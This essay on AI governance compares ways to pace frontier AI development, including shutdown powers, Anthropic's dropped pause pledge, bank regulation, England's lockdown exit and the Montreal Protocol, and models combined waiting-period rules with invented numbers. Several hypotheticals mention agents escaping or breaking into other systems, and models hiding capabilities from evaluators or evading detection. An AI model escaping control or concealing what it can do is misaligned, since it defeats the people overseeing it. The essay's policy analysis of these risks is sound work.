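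A shutdown order can also fail because other people depend on the model. Bureau of AI advises companies to record who can disable each important AI system, how long that takes and what else stops working, and to run a live drill where they can. The Kill Switch Act directs the secretary, when writing the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to switch their customers to a backup or an older model. Without such a backup, the secretary might well not order a shutdown that would disable hospital software, and the power would then go unused in the cases where the model mattered most.

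Pacing avoids some of these problems. An order to stop training a new model, or to stop using it for research, concerns a few known computing clusters, and no customers depend on the model yet. In September, OpenAI stopped such work within days. Checking that the work has stayed stopped is harder, because a company can move research to other machines or describe it as something else.

### Why a sensible promise may not be kept

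Promising in advance to use a power may not work as a remedy for officials' failure to use it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain. Its best policy is to announce that it will never build dams or levees there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere and nobody needs a levee. But once the houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government will build the levee after all. People who foresee this build on the flood plain.

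The government in this example is neither dishonest nor careless. It makes the best decision available at each moment, and the result is worse than if it had been unable to decide. In a simplified version of the paper's mathematics, let x be what people do first, π the policy the government chooses later, and S the value of the result to society. A government that chooses π afterwards treats x as settled and sets

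∂S/∂π = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of the expected policy on what people do, and set

∂S/∂π + (∂S/∂x)(∂x/∂π) = 0.

The government makes the promise because of the second term. By the time the promise falls due, people have already acted, so the term has disappeared and the government prefers a different policy.

The same thing can happen with a promised halt to AI training. Suppose a government announces that a company must stop training for six months if its agents cause a serious incident. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the halt would leave the company 8 units worse off and everybody else 2 units worse off, through lost or delayed benefits. An incident does 30 units of harm to outsiders. Careful containment costs the company 2 units and reduces the chance of an incident from 50% to 10%.

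| | Company expects the halt | Company expects no halt |
|---|---|---|
| Its expected cost if it is careful | 2 + 10% of 8 = 2.8 | 2 |
| Its expected cost if it is careless | 50% of 8 = 4 | 0 |
| What it does | Careful | Careless |
| Expected cost to everyone | 2 + 10% of 40 = 6 | 50% of 30 = 15 |

The promise is worth making. But suppose an incident happens anyway, and the company repairs the hole within a week. The harm is already done, so the halt would cost 10 more units without preventing anything. A government that decides at that point will cancel or shorten the halt. If the company expects this, it never pays for careful containment, and the expected cost rises from 6 to 15.

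The example exaggerates the problem, because a real halt would usually have some use. Engineers might find other holes, as OpenAI did when it searched in September. A government that expects more incidents also has a reason to keep its word, because each time it gives in, every company learns to expect it to give in again. This reason is strongest when many more incidents will follow, but it is weak if officials believe that AI is close to a point after which the rules will no longer matter, or if an election is a month away.

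### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability to the safeguards they would require. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, and to resume only when the safeguards were adequate. The policy was voluntary, but much more definite than anything its competitors had promised. It was also influential, and within nine months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks.

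From the start, Anthropic wrote that it might loosen the promised restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it added a broader exception, under which it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its contribution to the total risk would then be small.

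Anthropic did keep the parts of its policy that were easier to keep. In May 2025 it applied its stricter third level of safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. The safeguards required better security and filters to block help with biological weapons, but Anthropic could still release the model. It never had to pause training under the policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved much of the older, stricter list to the industry recommendations. It would consider delaying development if it had a significant lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe, but not if a competitor was close behind. In place of the pledge, it promised regular risk reports, some with outside review, and public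 safety goals that it described as nonbinding.

Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests had turned out to be too imprecise to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the policy seldom produced a clear case for stopping. The company had hoped governments would follow with rules for everyone, but they had not. Some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as security that could withstand the best-equipped intelligence services, were beyond what one company could build without government help. Its most important argument was that if careful developers paused while others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone.

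Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told the same magazine that the change showed how poorly prepared society was for catastrophic risks from AI. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually without ever triggering an alarm. Others objected that a pledge to stop is useful only if it applies when stopping is expensive, and that Anthropic had known in 2023 that it would have competitors.

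The change partly resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Much of the pledge's benefit came early, when it reassured employees and customers and gave other companies something to copy. By 2026 Anthropic had those benefits, and keeping the pledge could only lose it money and position. But nothing unexpected happens in the flood-plain example, whereas Anthropic said it had learned something, mainly about its tests and about Washington. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company abandoned a promise because the facts changed or because the promise became inconvenient, since the company will give the same explanation either way. It helps if the promise lists in advance which changes would cancel it. The 2024 version of Anthropic's pledge, which mentioned rivals, did this fairly well, and the original did it badly.

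Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, though no promise required it to. A company can therefore choose to slow down without a commitment. But nobody outside Anthropic could have counted on the delay, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down too had only an announcement to rely on.

Amodei still makes a promise of a sort. He wrote in November that Anthropic believes AI can be built safely and, as Common Dreams quotes him, that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise depends on a belief held by the people who would lose most by changing it. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to outlaw superintelligence, replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better. He is right about this promise, but a law can also fail to do what its sponsors promised.

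### Closing weak banks

The most developed example of a response fixed in advance comes from American banking. During the 1980s hundreds of savings and loan associations, which mostly lent money to home buyers, lost more than they were worth. Regulators had a standby power to close them but often left it unused, because closing them would have exhausted the fund that insured their depositors and many of the associations had friends in Congress. Some of the insolvent associations took bigger risks in the hope of recovering, since the insurance fund would bear the losses. The cleanup cost taxpayers well over $100 billion.

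In 1991 Congress replaced much of that discretion with a system called prompt corrective action. It sorts banks into five classes by their capital, roughly the owners' money that can absorb losses before depositors or the insurance fund lose anything. The law uses several measures of capital, and the figures here are for the simplest, capital as a share of total assets, as the rules stood in 2008.

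| Class | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No restriction |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital, and faces limits on growth and dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Regulators must also impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares or new managers |
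| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Regulators must generally take over the bank within 90 days |

The design addresses Kydland and Prescott's problem in two ways. Congress used the word "shall" for the important steps, so a regulator who does nothing breaks the law. The early steps are also small, and a regulator who only has to demand a plan from a bank at 3.9% is much less tempted to avoid acting than one who must either do nothing or close the bank. Regulators can still delay a closure if they document why another course would be better.

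After the financial crisis began, regulators closed more than 400 banks from 2008 to 2011. In June 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that prompt corrective action had not prevented widespread losses to the insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process because of low capital and then failed had cost the fund money. As a share of the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as the losses from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

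The auditors' main explanation was that capital signals trouble late. A bank's capital falls when the bank records losses on its loans, which may be a year or more after the loans went bad. Weak earnings, poor loan quality and heavy concentration in one kind of lending gave earlier warning. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, still counted as well capitalized when regulators closed it in September 2008.

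Regulators had often noticed these earlier signs and had discretionary powers to act on them, but the auditors found that they used those powers inconsistently. The mandatory responses were reliable but came late, so the auditors recommended that regulators consider adding earlier indicators to trigger them.

Someone can also evade an obligation by changing the measurement that triggers it. In May 2008, IndyMac, a California savings bank, received $18 million from its parent company. Its regulator, which Congress had tried to bind, let the bank count the money as if it had arrived by the end of March. This kept IndyMac in the top capital class on paper and spared it the restriction on brokered deposits. The bank failed in July.

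A pacing law with obligatory steps would face both problems. Steps triggered by incidents could start even later than the capital rules did, because a bank's capital declines through several classes, while an AI company may have no recorded incident until it has a serious one. If the steps depended on capability scores, companies and their evaluators would have the same opportunity IndyMac had whenever a score came close to a threshold. Even so, the banking law did what it could to make regulators act, and few people since 1991 have complained that regulators let hopelessly insolvent banks stay open for years.

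### What makes a promise hold

A legal duty increases the consequences of breaking a promise, and legislators can choose by how much. In the banking law, Congress required an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the insurance fund, and to explain why regulators did not prevent it. The Treasury's inspector general discovered IndyMac's backdated capital through such an investigation. Officials who know that someone will examine their decisions afterwards have a reason to follow the rule even if no court enforces it. A pacing law could require an investigation like this after every serious AI incident, including those in which officials decided not to act.

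Law can also support a company's own promise. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and it did not prevent the change. A longer notice period would be a modest improvement. If a weaker framework took effect only six months after publication, a company about to reach a limit could not remove the limit first. The EU AI Act goes further in one respect, since the Commission can accept safety commitments that a developer offers during a dispute and make them binding.

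Another weakness is that the company usually decides whether the condition for its promise has occurred, which outside verifiers could do instead. California's experts recommend licensed verifiers who would assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. But auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that they will be invited back, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing, according to CalMatters. The experts therefore recommend that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, and that it be able to revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence. Verification also achieves little unless the company has promised to act on the findings. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed did not oblige anyone to slow down, because the company had not promised to do so at that threshold.

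A third approach is to make the promise conditional on what rivals do. This answers the best argument for dropping the 2023 pledge, that a company which stops alone gives up its position without making anyone safer. The effect depends on the condition chosen. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead. If four companies of roughly equal ability all adopted that rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to delay. If each instead promised to slow down when the other three did, all four promises could take effect together, even in a close race.

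Reciprocal promises are hard to start because each company may wait for the others. Governments solved this problem in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by having it take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of them, had ratified it. A country could therefore sign without fear of being bound alone. AI companies could similarly make a commitment that takes effect once developers with, say, 80% of the computing power used for frontier training have signed. OpenAI's proposal for shared capability thresholds would need something like this to get started. A higher percentage protects the signatories better, but it also gives the last large company to sign more power to demand weaker terms. Competitors who agree to restrict their own output may also break antitrust law, so they would probably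 need government permission.

Each company would also have to know that the others had stopped. If companies check on one another through rumor and release dates, one mistaken suspicion could end the agreement, and real cheating could go unnoticed for months. Evaluators working inside all of the companies could tell each one whether the others were complying without revealing what those companies were building.

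## Rules that combine dates and triggers

A 60-day wait stays at 60 days however fast models improve, and an incident trigger leaves development unrestricted until something goes wrong. One law can use both a fixed schedule and an incident trigger. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) sorts pacing proposals partly by whether the limit depends on a condition. A single rule can also have one limit that always applies and a stricter one that applies only under a condition. There are four main ways to combine them.

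A standing schedule can tighten after a trigger. Some limit is then always in force, so a missed warning doesn't leave a company unrestricted, and the limit can grow when the evidence gets worse. Amodei's legal wait fits this design only loosely. According to the passage that Lifland quotes, a qualified agency could choose "to increase it substantially". Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's comparison of the wait to "a control rod" that limits the speed of the automation loop. In a nuclear reactor, operators push the control rods further in to slow the reaction, and in an emergency the safety system inserts them automatically. Amodei's wait has no equivalent of that automatic system, because he names no score or event that would oblige the agency to act. If the agency is timid, the wait stays where it started. He also mentions discretion only to lengthen the wait, not to shorten it again.

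A rule can instead keep a restriction in place until a set date has arrived and certain tests are met. The tests address the complaint that a date can arrive before anyone has fixed the problem. The date helps because a model that hides its behavior might pass every test on the first day. Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run works this way, lasting until January or until the company is satisfied, whichever is later.

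The third option is a schedule that legislators or officials must review at fixed intervals. They can change its numbers as knowledge improves, without waiting for a crisis.

Finally, a limit that starts with a trigger can be set to expire unless someone renews it. Restrictions caused by false alarms then end automatically, and emergency restrictions can't continue for years by default, which is what the Cato Institute's proposed time limits on emergency powers are meant to prevent. But the limit may expire before the danger has passed. That matters much less if a standing schedule also applies, because the company then returns to the ordinary wait instead of having no limit.

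### England's way out of lockdown

The best-documented case of a rule that combines earliest dates with tests is England's plan for ending its third national lockdown. The government published the plan on February 22, 2021, about seven weeks into the lockdown. The summary, *COVID-19 Response* (2021), set out four steps. Schools would reopen on March 8, at the start of step 1. Shops and outdoor restaurants could open no earlier than April 12, and indoor restaurants no earlier than May 17. The government hoped to remove all legal limits on social contact on June 21 at the earliest.

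Before each step, ministers had to decide whether four tests were met: vaccination was continuing successfully, evidence showed that vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths, infections did not threaten a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on hospitals, and new variants had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks. The plan also included many dates, although its slogan was "data, not dates".

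The government required at least five weeks between steps because it needed four weeks for the effects of one step to show up in the data and for scientists to analyze them, and it wanted to give a week's notice of the next. A pacing law could likewise base its waiting period on how long evaluators need to find out what a new model does when people use it for research. This period would be easier to defend than one chosen because it sounds moderate, and easier to change when evaluators get faster.

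Steps 2 and 3 went ahead on their earliest dates. Then the Delta variant, which spread more easily, became dominant. By mid-June, new cases had reached about 8,000 a day and were rising by about 64% a week, and hospital admissions in England were rising by 50% a week, according to Government Business' *Restrictions remain as vaccination programme accelerated*. On June 14, four weeks after step 3 and one week before step 4 was due, Prime Minister Boris Johnson postponed step 4 to July 19. The Independent reported that he said the four tests had not been met.

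The government used the extra weeks to speed up vaccination. The Prime Minister's Office (2021) announced that people over 40 would get their second dose after eight weeks, sooner than planned, and that around two-thirds of adults would have been offered both doses by July 19. The government still lifted some limits on weddings and wakes on June 21. Officials were also to check on July 5 whether step 4 could happen two weeks early, according to the website of Rebecca Harris (2021), a Conservative member of parliament, but they did not bring it forward.

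On July 12 Johnson confirmed that step 4 would go ahead a week later. By then cases had passed 30,000 a day, and in *PM statement at coronavirus press conference* (2021) he acknowledged that hospital admissions and deaths would rise. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4*, still said that all four tests had been met, because the link between cases and serious illness had weakened.

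Ministers judged the tests failed at 8,000 cases a day and met at almost four times that number. This was defensible because many more people had had a second dose and the weekly growth in cases had slowed from about 64% to an average of about 39%. But none of the four tests contained a number, which made the judgment hard for others to check. Journalists were also unsure what the tests required. The Independent described the infections test as requiring a continuous fall in infection rates, a standard the July 19 reopening would have failed badly.

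In February the government set June 21 as the earliest date for step 4, but in June it said the postponement would last "up to four weeks", which made July 19 sound like the latest. Once ministers have told the country when restrictions will end, a second postponement is much harder to announce than the first. It is impossible to know how much the tests still mattered by July 12.

The combined design still succeeded. The tests allowed a four-week delay that a fixed date would have ruled out, and the date gave businesses something to plan around, although they learned of the postponement only a week ahead. Ministers had promised that progress would be "cautious but irreversible", and they nearly kept that promise. When the Omicron variant arrived in December 2021, they brought back masks, COVID passes and advice to work from home for several weeks, but did not impose another lockdown.

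Anthropic's January check is weaker than England's plan in that outsiders have less to judge it by. The British government also assessed its own progress, but it published its tests in advance and released case and hospital figures every day, so anyone could dispute its conclusions. Anthropic has published neither a test nor the data it will use. There is some reason to think it would extend the delay if it had doubts. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But Anthropic could make its January decision more credible to outsiders by publishing three or four conditions in December.

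### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have also used scheduled reviews to tighten a limit, most successfully in the Montreal Protocol. In 1987, developed countries agreed to limit their consumption of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans. They would freeze consumption at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 20% below those levels from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. The 50% cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

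The negotiators expected to learn more, so they required a scientific, technical and economic assessment in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with expert panels reporting beforehand. They also made the cuts easy to change. For a chemical already on the list, the parties could adjust the cuts by a two-thirds vote if they failed to reach consensus, provided that the majority accounted for at least half of consumption. An adjustment took effect without ratification six months after formal notice and bound every party, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it.

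In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced within days that it would stop making them. In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In Copenhagen in November 1992, they brought the phase-out forward to the start of 1996 for developed countries. Developing countries had until 2010. Developed countries therefore had to end almost all use of CFCs two and a half years before the original treaty would have required them to halve it.

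This was easier than it would be for AI, for two reasons. A few companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes, so a faster phase-out was also a business opportunity for them. Scientists also measured the ozone layer with satellites, aircraft and ground stations that the producers did not control, whereas much of the best evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies whose work a review would restrict.

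The treaty's pace would also be too slow for AI. The parties first tightened it 33 months after signing. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 300-fold in that time. Reviewing a pacing rule every three months would limit the growth between reviews to about 1.7-fold. A quick vote would then matter more than the review itself, because quarterly expert reports achieve little if the legislature acts only every two years.

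### One rule, four histories

This hypothetical rule uses invented numbers. A company must wait at least 60 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and 120 days if the model crosses a set capability threshold. After a serious control incident, the company must stop using its newest models for AI research for 30 days, and officials can renew the stop only on the basis of new findings. Nobody can shorten the 120-day wait or change the threshold without a review.

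Two simpler rules are useful for comparison. The pure schedule imposes a fixed 60-day wait. The pure incident rule leaves the company unrestricted until a serious incident, which triggers the same renewable 30-day stop.

Suppose the company has just finished model A and will build models B, C and D in turn, with researchers using the best permitted model during each wait. If the new model makes research g times as fast as the permitted one, withholding it for W days delays the work by

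W × (1 − 1/g) days,

unless the researchers finish with the older model before the W days are up.

In a scenario of steady progress, each model makes research 10% faster than its predecessor did, but the problems get harder, so without any rule each successor still takes 120 days to build. A 60-day wait adds about 5.5 days of delay for each of the three models.

In the second history, an agent breaks into another company on day 90, and the developer repairs the fault within the 30-day stop. Model B then crosses the capability line and doubles the speed of research, and C doubles it again. Without any rule, B would take 120 days, C 60 days and D 30 days.

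The third history has a sudden jump and no incident. Model B crosses the line and makes research three times as fast, and C adds another 10%. The three models would take 120, 40 and 40 days. The last history has a false alarm. Progress is steady, but on day 90 the monitors report an escape, and investigators take the full 30 days to trace the report to a faulty log.

| History | Combined rule | Pure schedule | Pure incident rule |
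|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 16 days' delay | 16 | 0 |
| Visible incident, then rapid gains | 98 | 65 | 3 |
| Sudden jump, no incident | 89 | 49 | 0 |
| False alarm | 19 | 16 | 3 |

The combined rule adds 16 to 19 days of delay over roughly a year in the two harmless histories, where delay is unwanted, and about three months in the two dangerous ones, where delay is the purpose of the rule. The pure schedule adds almost the same delay in the harmless histories but much less in the dangerous ones.

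The pure incident rule does badly even in the history with an incident. The 30-day stop ends two or three days before model B is finished, so it restricts only model A, and that restriction hardly matters. If investigators made fresh findings and officials renewed the stop twice, until day 180, it would also cover B's first weeks, and the delay would rise from 3 days to about 34. An incident that comes before the dangerous model is useful mainly as information. A better rule might move the company's next model straight to the 120-day wait after a serious incident, whether or not that model has crossed the line.

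The combined rule also gives some delay if the evaluators miss the jump, whether because the test is saturated or because the model hides what it can do. The wait then stays at 60 days and the delay falls from 89 days to 49, the same as under the pure schedule. A rule that relied on the capability line alone would give no delay.

The standing wait also helps with measurement. An indicator trigger on its own has to be set well below the dangerous level. With the wait, the model is already off limits while evaluators test it, so the trigger can be set at the dangerous level if they get an answer within 60 days. That is about half the time METR's findings on Anthropic took to become public, so evaluators would need to be inside the company with their tests ready when training ends. Otherwise the law should keep a model off limits until they have a result.

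These figures somewhat overstate how well all three rules would work, because they assume that companies obey, that the line is in the right place and that no company splits its improvements into steps too small to count. The jump from 60 to 120 days also gives a developer a strong reason to finish just under the line. A wait that grew gradually with the score would remove that incentive, though a court would find it harder to apply. Three months is still far short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

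Each part of a combined rule must be checked, but the checks overlap. Lifland argues that even limits that don't mention compute, such as delays to using a new model internally, need verified reports of how a company uses its chips, because the company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. The same records would cover all three limits, so an auditor who can enforce the simple schedule can enforce the combined rule with little extra work. Separate evaluators still need to judge whether a model has crossed the capability line and whether an event counts as an incident.

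### Should tightening be automatic and loosening a decision?

In the illustrative rule, a high score or a serious incident tightens the limit automatically, but only a review can loosen it. There are good reasons for this difference.

A company and its government most want an exception when a rule tightens, and an automatic step is harder to bargain away. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models under "a well-defined administrative process" that prevents arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports that power but thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable, because people can measure so little about risk so far. A fixed step from 60 to 120 days avoids some of these disputes because it requires a score, not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

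Loosening limits is different because good news about AI is ambiguous, and a year without incidents may only mean that models have become better at avoiding detection. The developer also holds most of the evidence, and has a reason to share that evidence if it needs a favorable decision. Pachocki would put the burden on developers, keeping limits in place until their ability to monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

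The two possible mistakes also differ in size. In the illustration, keeping an ordinary model off limits for 120 days instead of 60 loses about 5.5 extra days. If a model triples the speed of research, releasing it after 60 days gives up 40 days. If a day matters equally in both cases, reviewers should keep the longer wait unless they are at least 88% sure that the model is ordinary.

The main objection to such rules is that they only ever tighten. In August 2006 British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives, and within months passengers in Europe and the United States could carry only small containers of liquid on board. Many airports still enforce the limit 20 years later. Officials are blamed if something goes wrong after they lift a restriction, but not for leaving a pointless one in place. The Montreal Protocol does little to answer the objection, because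 its parties used their adjustments almost entirely to tighten. Tightening was right for CFCs, which the world could do without, but slower AI progress also delays medicines and other benefits.

England's experience suggests the opposite. Ministers who had promised to be cautious reopened everything while cases were climbing, because the restrictions hurt almost everybody every day. Whether a pacing rule lasts would probably depend on who notices its effects. A 120-day wait that slightly slows a few laboratories might survive for decades out of inertia. A wait that made a large company lose its lead would face intense pressure, and companies have already loosened their own rules in 2026 without officials' involvement.

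Even with perfectly fair officials, a fixed capability line will cover more models over time. Capability keeps rising, so eventually every frontier model will be above the line and subject to the 120-day wait, and the combined rule will have become a stricter fixed schedule. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by proposing a cap on the capability of models used for AI research that could be raised over time. In a law, the line should rise only when safeguards have improved enough to justify it, and someone has to decide when they have.

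A compulsory review can guard against inertia. The law could require reviewers to decide every quarter whether to keep, raise or lower the line, and to publish their reasons, including what evidence would change their minds. If they missed the deadline, the old line would stay in force, but a company could ask a court to order a decision.

Reviewers can also loosen a limit in small steps, with enough time between them to see the effect, as England did. They could cut the wait from 120 days to 90, watch one full generation of models, and only then return to 60. The parties to the Montreal Protocol instead made a narrow exception. After 1996 they let producers keep making small amounts of CFCs for asthma inhalers, which had no adequate replacement yet, and approved the quantities each year. A pacing agency could similarly let a company use a withheld model on one project, such as testing a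 vaccine, without shortening the wait for anything else.

Lifland would instead pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, resuming as slowly as possible only if the negotiations failed. Most decisions would then be about loosening restrictions, as they were in England, and companies would have to justify each change. This plan avoids the risk of a trigger firing too late or not at all. But legislators would have to accept the full burden of a pause at the beginning, before they had any evidence from scores or incidents that it was needed.
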